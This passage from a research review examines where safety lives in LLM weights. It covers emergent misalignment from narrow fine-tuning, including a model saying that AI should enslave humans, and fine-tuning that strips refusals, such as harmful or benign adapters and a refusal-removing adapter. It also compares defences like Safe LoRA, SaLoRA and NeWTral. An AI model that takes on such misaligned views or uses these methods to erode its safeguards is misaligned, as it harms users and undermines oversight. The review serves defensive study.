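Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. They describe these as directions in which any change has a large effect, whatever the model is learning. This fits the results for the two smallest models very well. In the three larger ones, the leading directions seem to amplify harmful learning more than useful learning, which could reflect something specific to safety. One of these models is Llama-2-7B, whose chat version Wei and colleagues studied. But the evidence is weak. A one-point change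 in GSM8K accuracy would shift the figures in the table for the 7B models by 10 to 14 percentage points, and when Llama-2-7B learned from the mixed data, leading and random directions gave identical harmfulness scores.

Removing the leading directions from the mixed update is closer to what a developer would want to do with contaminated data. Removing more of these directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical performance. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but mathematical performance faster, so targeting the alignment subspace was worse than choosing directions at random.

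Several checks support this result. In two Qwen models, general knowledge and refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, so the drop in harmfulness did not come from damaging the models or making them overcautious. Projecting one layer at a time gave no better separation in the ten layers tested in the smallest Qwen model. The results also held for a Llama model safety-trained with direct preference optimisation.

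### Do harmful and useful training use different directions?

Some other set of directions, outside the leading ones, might still be specific to safety. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with each other. For each of two updates, they took just enough of the strongest directions to hold a chosen share of its energy, and put them into the columns of matrices Q and R. Their measure, mode subspace overlap, is

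MSO = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in the two sets. It is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. In a space of d dimensions, random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. Two random sets of 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions would thus score about 0.02.

Alignment and harmful training push refusals in opposite directions, so both should use a safety subspace if one exists. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. This may be because both started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developers' own training. That can't explain the result for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues made safe themselves, where the safety update overlapped most with the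 later mathematics update and much less with the harmful one, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same dataset.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar test on activations, using 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. At each layer, they recorded the hidden representation of the last token the model generated. The representations of the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those of the mathematics problems. They take this as evidence against a safety subspace in activations.

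But groups of activations can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every harmless prompt gives a point (x, 1) and every harmful one a point (x, −1), with x varying from prompt to prompt. Both groups span the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, and more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The activation test shows that harmful prompts don't have their own set of strong directions, but it doesn't rule out a linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

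Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can strongly affect refusal in a particular model. They distinguish this local control from a stable subspace that contains only safety.

### Do different datasets find the same region?

Both studies found that the parts most important for safety also support general ability. Neither shows whether the remainder that Wei and colleagues isolated is a real component or depends on the data they used to find it.

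Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, is the most direct follow-up. They argue that a real safety region should come out the same whichever harmful requests researchers use to look for it. They applied four published methods, each to ten datasets, and measured the agreement by intersection over union:

IoU = parts selected with every dataset / parts selected with at least one dataset

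An IoU of 1 means perfect agreement. They also calculated the IoU after excluding the parts that the same method identified as important for ordinary instructions.

| Parts selected | IoU | IoU without the shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| single weights, scored by effect on the model's error | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| single weights, scored by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| rows and columns of matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
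| weights in an adapter | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The first two rows use the scores from Wei and colleagues. The fourth method looks for whole safety layers, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce its final step. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region.

These figures are better than they look, because agreement across all ten selections is a very strict test. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common, yet agreement reached 0.29 with the first score on Llama-2-7B-chat for selections of that size. Some weights are therefore selected repeatedly, but this doesn't show that they are specific to safety, since both scores depend partly on the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset.

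The agreement also depended on how similar the datasets were. With the row-and-column method on a Llama 3 model, the selected region seemed to stabilize as Li and colleagues added more datasets from one source. Adding a dataset from another source then cut the remaining overlap by 23.7%. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the two weight scores selected more similar regions for more similar harms. Repairs that make a model safe seem to vary in much the same way. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found that the weight corrections for adapters trained in different domains point in nearly unrelated directions.

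Li and colleagues offer several explanations. Safety might be spread through the network and depend on the input, or its region might have no sharp boundary. Other neurons might also take over when someone freezes the region, which would fit Wei and colleagues' experiment, where freezing failed. None of this contradicts the finding that removing certain weights can stop refusals, because Li and colleagues measured how consistent the methods are and did not dispute that the methods work in particular settings.

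### Sparse changes do not mark a location

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made sparse updates to models' weights, spread over nearly all the matrices in every layer. Some of these models had learned from human preferences. Only the layer normalisation parameters, which rescale activations, stayed almost completely unchanged. Since the updates were also nearly full-rank, there was no small subspace or group of layers that a developer could protect to preserve a trait.

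They also repeated two training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time, and ended up with almost the same models. In one run 94.0% of the weights matched those from full training, and in the other 90.5% did. Average test scores were slightly higher. However, they had to do the full training first to find out which weights to train. The tests covered reasoning and mathematics, but not refusals.

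Different runs tended to change the same weights. With only the random seed changed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. When the seed, the data and the algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, and 33% in the reverse direction, against 23% and 13% expected by chance.

Where the visible changes occur seems to depend mostly on how the original model happens to be arranged, and much less on what it is learning. *The Path Not Taken* compared five runs that started from one model and used different data, including mathematics, programming and a broad mixture. They too changed many of the same weights, but the extra overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the starting weights in a way that left the model's behaviour unchanged. The model's arrangement therefore explains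 the overlap better than the idea that training always finds the same component.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on examples changes models in shared directions, but reinforcement learning does not. Two reinforcement learning runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated directions. The paper also found most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread quite evenly. Either way, the location of the changed weights is poor evidence of where a new disposition is stored.

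### Why a tiny adapter can still be enough

All of this is consistent with the success of rank-1 refusal adapters. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the sum of ten weights is above a threshold. Raising any one weight far enough makes it refuse, but the refusal is not stored in that weight alone. Lowering any of the other nine can undo it, and raising all ten a little could have produced the same refusal.

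An adapter may only slightly adjust a model that can already recognise harmful requests and decline them. The update is also small partly because of the method, since a rank-1 adapter can only produce a rank-1 change.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that gradients from refusal examples occupy a low-rank subspace, and that a single general refusal is nearly enough to span it. This is good evidence that many refusals push a given model in much the same direction, and it helps explain why so little training is enough. It would be evidence that safety has its own region only if useful examples pushed the model in other directions, and the updates that Ponkshe and colleagues compared suggest that they often don't.

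The orthogonality that Mou and colleagues reported has a similar limit. They compared the adapter's directions with those of the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with each other. A safety update can be orthogonal to the original weights and still overlap with later updates. For example, if a weight matrix uses only the first of three directions, a safety update along the second is orthogonal to it and doesn't disturb its existing behavior. Later training on mathematics may also use the second direction, and its update would then overlap completely with the safety update.

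An adapter can leave a model's mathematical ability intact but be vulnerable to later mathematics training if it has been merged into the model's weights. Keeping the adapter separate and frozen protects its weights, but later training can still change the activations it receives.

### What the linear tests can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for linear subspaces. A behaviour can also depend on combinations of weights. If it depends on the product of two weights that are both zero, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both does. Testing each weight separately would miss them both.

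Safety could also depend on the input. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used synthetic tasks and found that safety training makes small changes to the MLP weights, which push unsafe inputs towards the null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Jailbreaks produce activations more like those of safe inputs, so the model processes them as safe. If that is right, safe behaviour depends on how the weights and the input interact, and a list of important weights would describe only part of it.

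A more direct challenge comes from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that safety is sensitive to a few directions in weight space, and they define these differently from Ponkshe and colleagues. For a small weight change Δ, now written as one long vector, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities the model gives to safe answers. Ponkshe and colleagues instead ranked directions by how far alignment training had moved the weights. Their results don't rule out a subspace that is sensitive by F's measure, because a small further change could still do great damage in a direction where the weights had moved very little.

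Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. That fits their theory, but neural networks often have a few very sensitive directions, and useful abilities may depend on the same ones. The small sample may also have exaggerated the effect, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100.

Their theory also explains how a test at the start of training could be misleading. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's error can bend later steps towards them. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive subspace grows with the square of the training time, and the early loss of safety grows with the fourth power of that time. They call this loss inevitable only when the curvature does point that way, which they found too expensive to measure. A simpler score, based on F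 and the finished update, mostly separated harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning. It did not work clearly for LoRA adapters, where a small, contained change would be most useful.

A safety subspace might also be easier to find using sparse-autoencoder features than raw activations. Wang and colleagues, who built the SAILS adapter from such features, prove that a search using the features can identify the subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a search using raw activations cannot. However, the proof assumes that a fixed set of safety features exists, so it cannot show that real models have a safety subspace.

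*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that researchers have found localised components for refusal in particular models. It concludes that some refusal behaviour may be modular, but that this doesn't mean that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues that safety and general learning are entangled in ordinary models. Its method rewrites the weights in a new form before further training, so that the parts critical for safety are more clearly separated from those that adapt to the new task.

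## Does a small change in parameters keep the change in behaviour small?

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly more generally. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a good test of whether small updates have small effects.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

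The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it, for example for teaching, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers.

The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the change. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly use eight open-ended questions instead, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

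### Nine rank-1 adapters

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, using a rank-1 adapter on the MLP down-projection of each of nine layers. Together these adapters have about 170,000 trainable parameters, or about 0.001% of the model's total. The trained model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Rank-32 adapters on every matrix, with about 800 times as many trainable parameters, raised the rate only to 18.8%.

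The researchers interpret each adapter as an if-then rule, where the row a determines when it acts and the column b determines what it does. At any token, the nine values of a·x, one per adapter, determine the adapters' combined effect.

Soligo and colleagues sorted the model's answers into four groups, by whether they were aligned and whether they were about medicine, and trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart from these nine numbers. Every classifier was right more than 60% of the time, and the best, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%, so the signal was real but weak. It became clearer when they used only the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Two adapters then accounted for nearly all of the separation between medical and non-medical misalignment, while six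 helped to separate misaligned from aligned answers on other subjects. They concluded that six adapters carry general misalignment and two carry medical misalignment, which leaves one in neither group. Steering the model with subsets of the adapters supported this division.

Despite having so few parameters, the update therefore taught the model a general tendency to behave badly as well as something specific to the training data.

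### Do different datasets produce the same change?

Soligo and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that represents misalignment in general. They averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. When they added this vector to the original model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned. Projecting one such vector out of the nine-adapter model's activations cut misalignment from 11.25% to 1%.

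Removing the same vector from a different model also reduced misalignment, from 20.2% to 4.5%. That model had been trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, with rank-32 adapters on every matrix. The result suggests that both datasets had strengthened something the original model already contained.

A version with just one rank-1 adapter complicates this. The adapter's column b and the vector from the activations both cause misalignment, but their cosine similarity was only 0.04, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. This may be partly because b contains the shared direction along with a lot of noise. Removing the shared direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, compared with 76% when the researchers removed it from the activations at the same layer. Later layers also seem to turn the two vectors into similar changes, since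 their effects further on in the network reached a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two small updates can therefore be almost at right angles where they enter the network and still produce much the same behaviour.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) reports that weight updates from different narrow, harmful datasets also overlap, with high cosine similarity and shared low-dimensional subspaces. Models whose weights lie between those of two such fine-tunes are consistently harmful too. However, Ponkshe and colleagues found strong overlap between harmful updates and useful ones that started from the same weights, so overlap alone isn't a sign of shared misalignment.

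The case for a single misalignment direction has since weakened. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the datasets used to support it all consisted of people asking for advice. In Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

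The format of the data seems to matter as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. To test this, they measured each question's distance from the training data using the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because they first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the best layer for each model.

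*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* also found that the directions for different datasets were only partly shared in Qwen2.5-32B. The directions for financial advice and extreme sports had a raw similarity of 0.57, but this fell to 0.04 after a correction for the directions in which the model's activations already vary a lot. The most similar pair of datasets, insecure code and medical advice, had a corrected similarity of 0.27. Repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Related datasets may well share a direction, as the successful transfer from medical advice to extreme sports suggests, but a developer can't rely on one direction to catch every kind of misalignment.

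### How robust is the effect?

Some researchers have reported that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Betley and colleagues cite work in which further training on a few harmless examples notably reduced it, even when the examples were about another subject. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

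Training on just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and with the single adapter it stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again. Studies claiming that a few good examples reverse emergent misalignment, or protect against its return, should therefore check whether answer length explains the result.

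Rao and colleagues also cast doubt on a proposed warning sign of misalignment, a sharp turn in the adapter's direction during training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had reported such a turn at about the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's path just before and just after each point in training. They found a sharp turn around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and later phases had many turns whether the model was getting better or worse. Monitoring the weights of a small adapter may not reveal when the model's behaviour changes.

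Rao and colleagues still reproduced emergent misalignment in these tests, even with one rank-1 adapter. They did not test whether misalignment directions transfer between models, so their results do not affect the evidence on transfer. Their experiments mostly used one model and one dataset, so the effect of answer length may differ with others. They also saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used to test their refusal adapters.

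### Narrow and general solutions

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) shows that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but that training needs an extra penalty to produce this narrow result.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's:

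D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability from the original model, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two models agree. If the original model gave each of two words a probability of 50% and the fine-tuned one gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Training then minimises

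error on the training data + λD

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution reached a lower error on the training data than the narrow one. It was also more stable, meaning that disturbing it did less damage, and it had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pre-training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports two more findings from the same work. The general solution needs a smaller change to the weights, which makes it more efficient, and a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general again.

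This would explain why ordinary training ends up with general misalignment, which fits the data well with only a small change in parameters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only how the learning rate rises and falls during training. None of their runs was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training error. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training error fell.

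Kaczér and colleagues tested ways of keeping the change narrow, using rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was the KL penalty. Another, Interleaving++, adds 5% harmless examples to the training data, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training subject. A method that only narrows the change should lower the first percentage and leave the second unchanged.

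| Training data | Questions | No defence | KL penalty | Interleaving++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | general | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| | same subject | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal advice | general | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 |
| | same subject | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical advice | general | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| | same subject | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security advice | general | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 |
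| | same subject | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment, but also between 31% and 62% of the misalignment in the training subject. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the bad examples themselves, so it discouraged the model from learning them. The penalty can also block useful learning. On an invented form of arithmetic where the operators swap meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but fine-tuning with the penalty never got above 1%. The penalty slightly improved the learning of Faroese, however, so the problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what the model already does.

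With the added examples, the model kept nearly all of what it had learned in each subject and lost at least 92% of its general misalignment. These are single runs, but the pattern held for all four datasets. The adapter had the same rank throughout, so its size can't explain why some of the changes were narrow and others broad.

### Would a smaller or larger adapter help?

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found broader misalignment at lower ranks in Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

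Larger updates are not necessarily safe. The same experiment on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave rates of about 2% or less at every rank, but full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of 22%. Keeping the weights close to their original values didn't recreate the effect of a low rank. When the researchers penalised the distance the weights moved during full fine-tuning on insecure code, general misalignment stayed near 1% or below, even as the model stopped learning to write insecure code.

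Steering training away from a misalignment direction can increase misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering away from random directions lowered it slightly. The study suggests that training compensated by strengthening the trait that the steering suppressed.

Limiting the change in parameters therefore does not limit the change in behaviour. How far a change in behaviour spreads depends at least as much on the training data, the original model and what the training rewards or penalises.

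Good behaviour learned in training can instead spread too little. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training Claude on ethical dilemmas like those in a test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training it on a much smaller set of conversations in which it advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well on the test and better in an audit.

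## Can later training be kept from undoing a model's safety?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained a rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 3.03% to 86.67%. The average harmfulness of its answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of the new answers must have been fairly mild.

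The size of the effect varies a lot. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) also trained on Alpaca but counted only answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. With a rank-16 adapter, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 23.7% for the same Llama model and from 1.4% to 11.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) mixed in unsafe examples to get a reliable effect, because they found that the harm from harmless data was too inconsistent across datasets and training settings.

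Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. In a linear layer, the gradient is GXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs and G measures how the error changes with the layer's outputs. Suppose some of the weights, W_S, matter for safety. If harmless inputs also activate these weights, so that W_S X isn't zero, the gradient will generally overlap with them and training will disturb them.

They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations in the original model, to recognise harmful prompts with safe replies. Its accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer after fine-tuning. The activations had moved, so later layers might no longer respond to them with a refusal. A classifier trained on the new activations might still find the distinction, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost it.

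Wei and colleagues had already found that freezing the weights most important for refusals gives little protection. The newer defences mostly restrict directions instead.

### Safe LoRA: keep the update inside the alignment subspace

Safe LoRA corrects an adapter after training. It needs no data, only the weights of the model before and after its developers aligned it. For each weight matrix, the difference is

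V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

and the matrix that projects onto the columns of V is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying an adapter's update ΔW by Ĉ keeps only the part of the update that lies in the directions along which alignment changed the matrix's output. Hsu and colleagues assume that the removed part is what endangers safety.

Projecting every matrix would also discard much of what the adapter has learned, so they first measure how much the projection would change each one:

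similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW only where the similarity is below a threshold τ. Hsu and colleagues mostly used C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ instead of Ĉ, because it took about 1/250 of the time to compute and worked slightly better.

On the Alpaca adapter, Safe LoRA reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 86.67% to 6.67%. In another test, an adapter trained on 1,000 conversations to summarise and 100 harmful examples raised the summary score from 34% to 50.66%, but the model then answered 45.45% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA cut this to 8.79% by projecting seven of the 64 adapted matrices, which lowered the summary score only to 49.79%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had to project about 35% of the adapted matrices and reduced attack success only from 20.61% to 10.30%.

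A test with purely harmful data looks even better, but it is less informative because deleting the adapter would have given the same results. Attack success fell from 95.76% to the original 3.03%, and the conversation quality score returned almost exactly to its original value.

The geometry may not work as described. If V is square and has full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, but the exact version still reduced harmfulness, so either V lacked full rank or numerical errors played a part. The faster C rescales each direction by s²/‖V‖, where s is the corresponding singular value of V, so it nearly erases the weak directions and isn't a true projection. Some of the benefit may therefore come from just shrinking the update.

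The method also ignores the sign of a change. An adapter with ΔW = −V would exactly undo alignment, but Ĉ would leave it untouched because it lies entirely inside the alignment subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading alignment directions aren't specific to safety, which is another reason to doubt the method.

### SaLoRA: keep the update away from safety features

SaLoRA seems to do the opposite. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and recorded the output of each weight matrix, WX_h. They put the 32 strongest output directions into a matrix U and built a fixed block:

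C = I − UUᵀ

During training, the adapter's output passes through this block, so the adapter adds CBAx instead of BAx. This output has no component along the 32 protected directions, whatever the adapter learns.

Both methods can plausibly protect safety because they build their subspaces from different things. Safe LoRA uses the change that alignment made to the weights, while SaLoRA uses the model's outputs on harmful prompts. Suppose the output space has three directions, alignment changed the weights along the first two, and harmful prompts produce outputs along only the first. If an adapter adds (3, 4, 5), Safe LoRA keeps (3, 4, 0) and SaLoRA keeps (0, 4, 5).

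Safe LoRA treats a change along the first direction as consistent with alignment, while SaLoRA treats it as interference with the signal that triggers a refusal. SaLoRA's assumption seems safer because the method blocks changes of either sign. But harmful prompts may share their strongest directions with harmless ones, in which case blocking these changes protects general features rather than safety specifically.

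Li and colleagues compared the two methods after training on Alpaca at rank 16. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Plain adapter | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

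The test requests came from AdvBench, as did the prompts used to build the block, and this overlap probably favours SaLoRA. SaLoRA averaged 62.9% on commonsense questions and the plain adapter 59.2%, so the protection didn't reduce accuracy. This result depended on starting the adapter from directions relevant to the new task. With the usual random start, SaLoRA did worse than a plain adapter, perhaps because the block interferes with the gradients.

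### Weakening and strengthening directions

CSULoRA is a gentler version of Safe LoRA. It also starts from V, but it uses both the output and input directions of V, keeping enough of each to hold 95% of the energy. The projections onto these two subspaces, P_L and P_R, split an update ΔW into four blocks. One block, P_L ΔW P_R, lies inside both subspaces, two lie inside only one of them, and the last lies outside both.

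The first block stays as it is. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the energy of that block and E_ref is the energy of the first block plus 5% of the total. For example, if the first block has an energy of 10 and the others 10, 20 and 60, E_ref is 15. The three multipliers are then 0.6, 0.43 and 0.2, so the block that dominates the update shrinks most. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

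Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. Attack success rose from 2.69% to 60.58% with a plain adapter and fell to 1.73% after the correction. The corrected model kept about 60% of its gain in following instructions. Safe LoRA, at its default threshold, didn't help this model (attack success was 62.12%), but on Gemma-3-4B it cut attack success from 48.85% to 4.04%. Its success evidently depends on the model and the threshold.

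These three methods assume that whoever fine-tunes the model wants it to stay safe. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, instead strengthen the model before anyone else gets it. They take the change that alignment made, ΔW_align, and add an extra amount of its k strongest output directions:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α Proj_k(ΔW_align)

They set k to six, the smallest number of directions that reproduced the aligned model's safety, and α to 1.25, which makes the leading part of the alignment update 2.25 times as strong. They tested this on a Llama-2-7B model that they had aligned using 65,600 human preference examples.

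After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, attack success was 9% with LoX and 63% without it. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, it was 7% with LoX and 52% without it. Mixing a few safety examples into the training data worked better for Dolly (0%) but hardly helped against the harmful data (57%). An attacker who knows about LoX could train for longer, so LoX is best seen as increasing the amount of training an attack needs.

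LoX depends on the same leading directions, but its success is compatible with that finding because strengthening a direction can make refusals harder to weaken even if the direction also affects other abilities.

### A different correction for each adapter

Many people now download adapters trained by strangers. *You Snooze, You Lose* measures how much the safety of these adapters depends on their training data. The researchers trained pairs of adapters for seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, in eight domains such as medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one adapter in each pair only on domain data, and the other on the same data with safety examples mixed in. On average, attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time with the first kind of adapter and 1.4% of the time with the second.

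These were base models, which had no refusal behavior to lose, so the difference measures what safety data adds to an adapter, not how much safety a domain adapter removes.

Subtracting an unsafe adapter's update from its safe partner's gives the correction that would make the unsafe adapter safe. In Qwen2.5-7B, corrections for different domains had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30. The unsafe and safe adapters in a pair had a similarity of 0.207. A single fixed direction therefore can't repair every adapter, although the measurement doesn't rule out a larger subspace that covers several domains.

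It is less clear that the corrections differ because of their domains, since Wang and colleagues' steering vectors for a single task also varied with the random start. Comparing several corrections within one domain would help separate the effect of the domain from that of the random start.

The corrections have a similar effect on activations. A corrected adapter moved the activations of harmful prompts by 36.7 units along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, but moved those of harmless domain questions by only 6.1.

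The paper's method, Neural Weight Translation or NeWTral, learns to predict the correction from the adapter's own weights. Its training examples are the pairs of adapters, and once trained it needs no further data. It uses two networks for each shape of adapter matrix:

- A cautious network makes small changes and preserves nearly all the domain knowledge, but leaves more harmful answers.
- An aggressive network makes large changes. It maps adapters for different domains to nearly the same point (their average similarity rises to 0.909, against 0.085 for adapters that really were trained with safety data), and accuracy on knowledge questions falls by 23 points.

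A third, smaller network looks at statistics such as the mean and size of the weights and chooses a number g between 0 and 1 for each matrix. The corrected matrix is

W_c = (1 − g) W_cautious + g W_aggressive

The values of g correlated at 0.85 with the size of the correction each matrix needed, even though this network was never given the safe adapter.

On adapters kept out of its training, NeWTral cut average attack success from about 70% to 13% and scored 88% for retaining domain knowledge, a measure of how closely the new answers resemble the old ones rather than of the share of facts retained. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average. When the researchers left a whole domain out of the training, attack success in that domain rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points on one of the three safety measures.

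The older defences did poorly in the same study. CSULoRA reduced attack success only from 54.14% to 43.63%, and SaLoRA didn't reduce it at all. The paper attributes this to their reliance on one fixed subspace. But the training was also much heavier than in the original tests, with up to 500 passes over the data, so the comparison can't show that the fixed subspace was the cause.

NeWTral was less effective on adapters from outside the laboratory. Of 14 downloaded from a public hub, 12 improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Overall, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. It fell from 63% to 16% for an adapter that gave risky financial advice, but only from 80% to 42% for one made specifically to remove refusals. Five of the 14 were made for instruction-tuned models but tested on base models, so their results don't show how they would behave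 in normal use.

The correction isn't reliable for individual prompts either. Across 1,000 harmful requests to the downloaded adapters, it changed 207 answers from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful. Automated jailbreaks still succeeded against the corrected laboratory adapters about 28% to 33% of the time by one measure.

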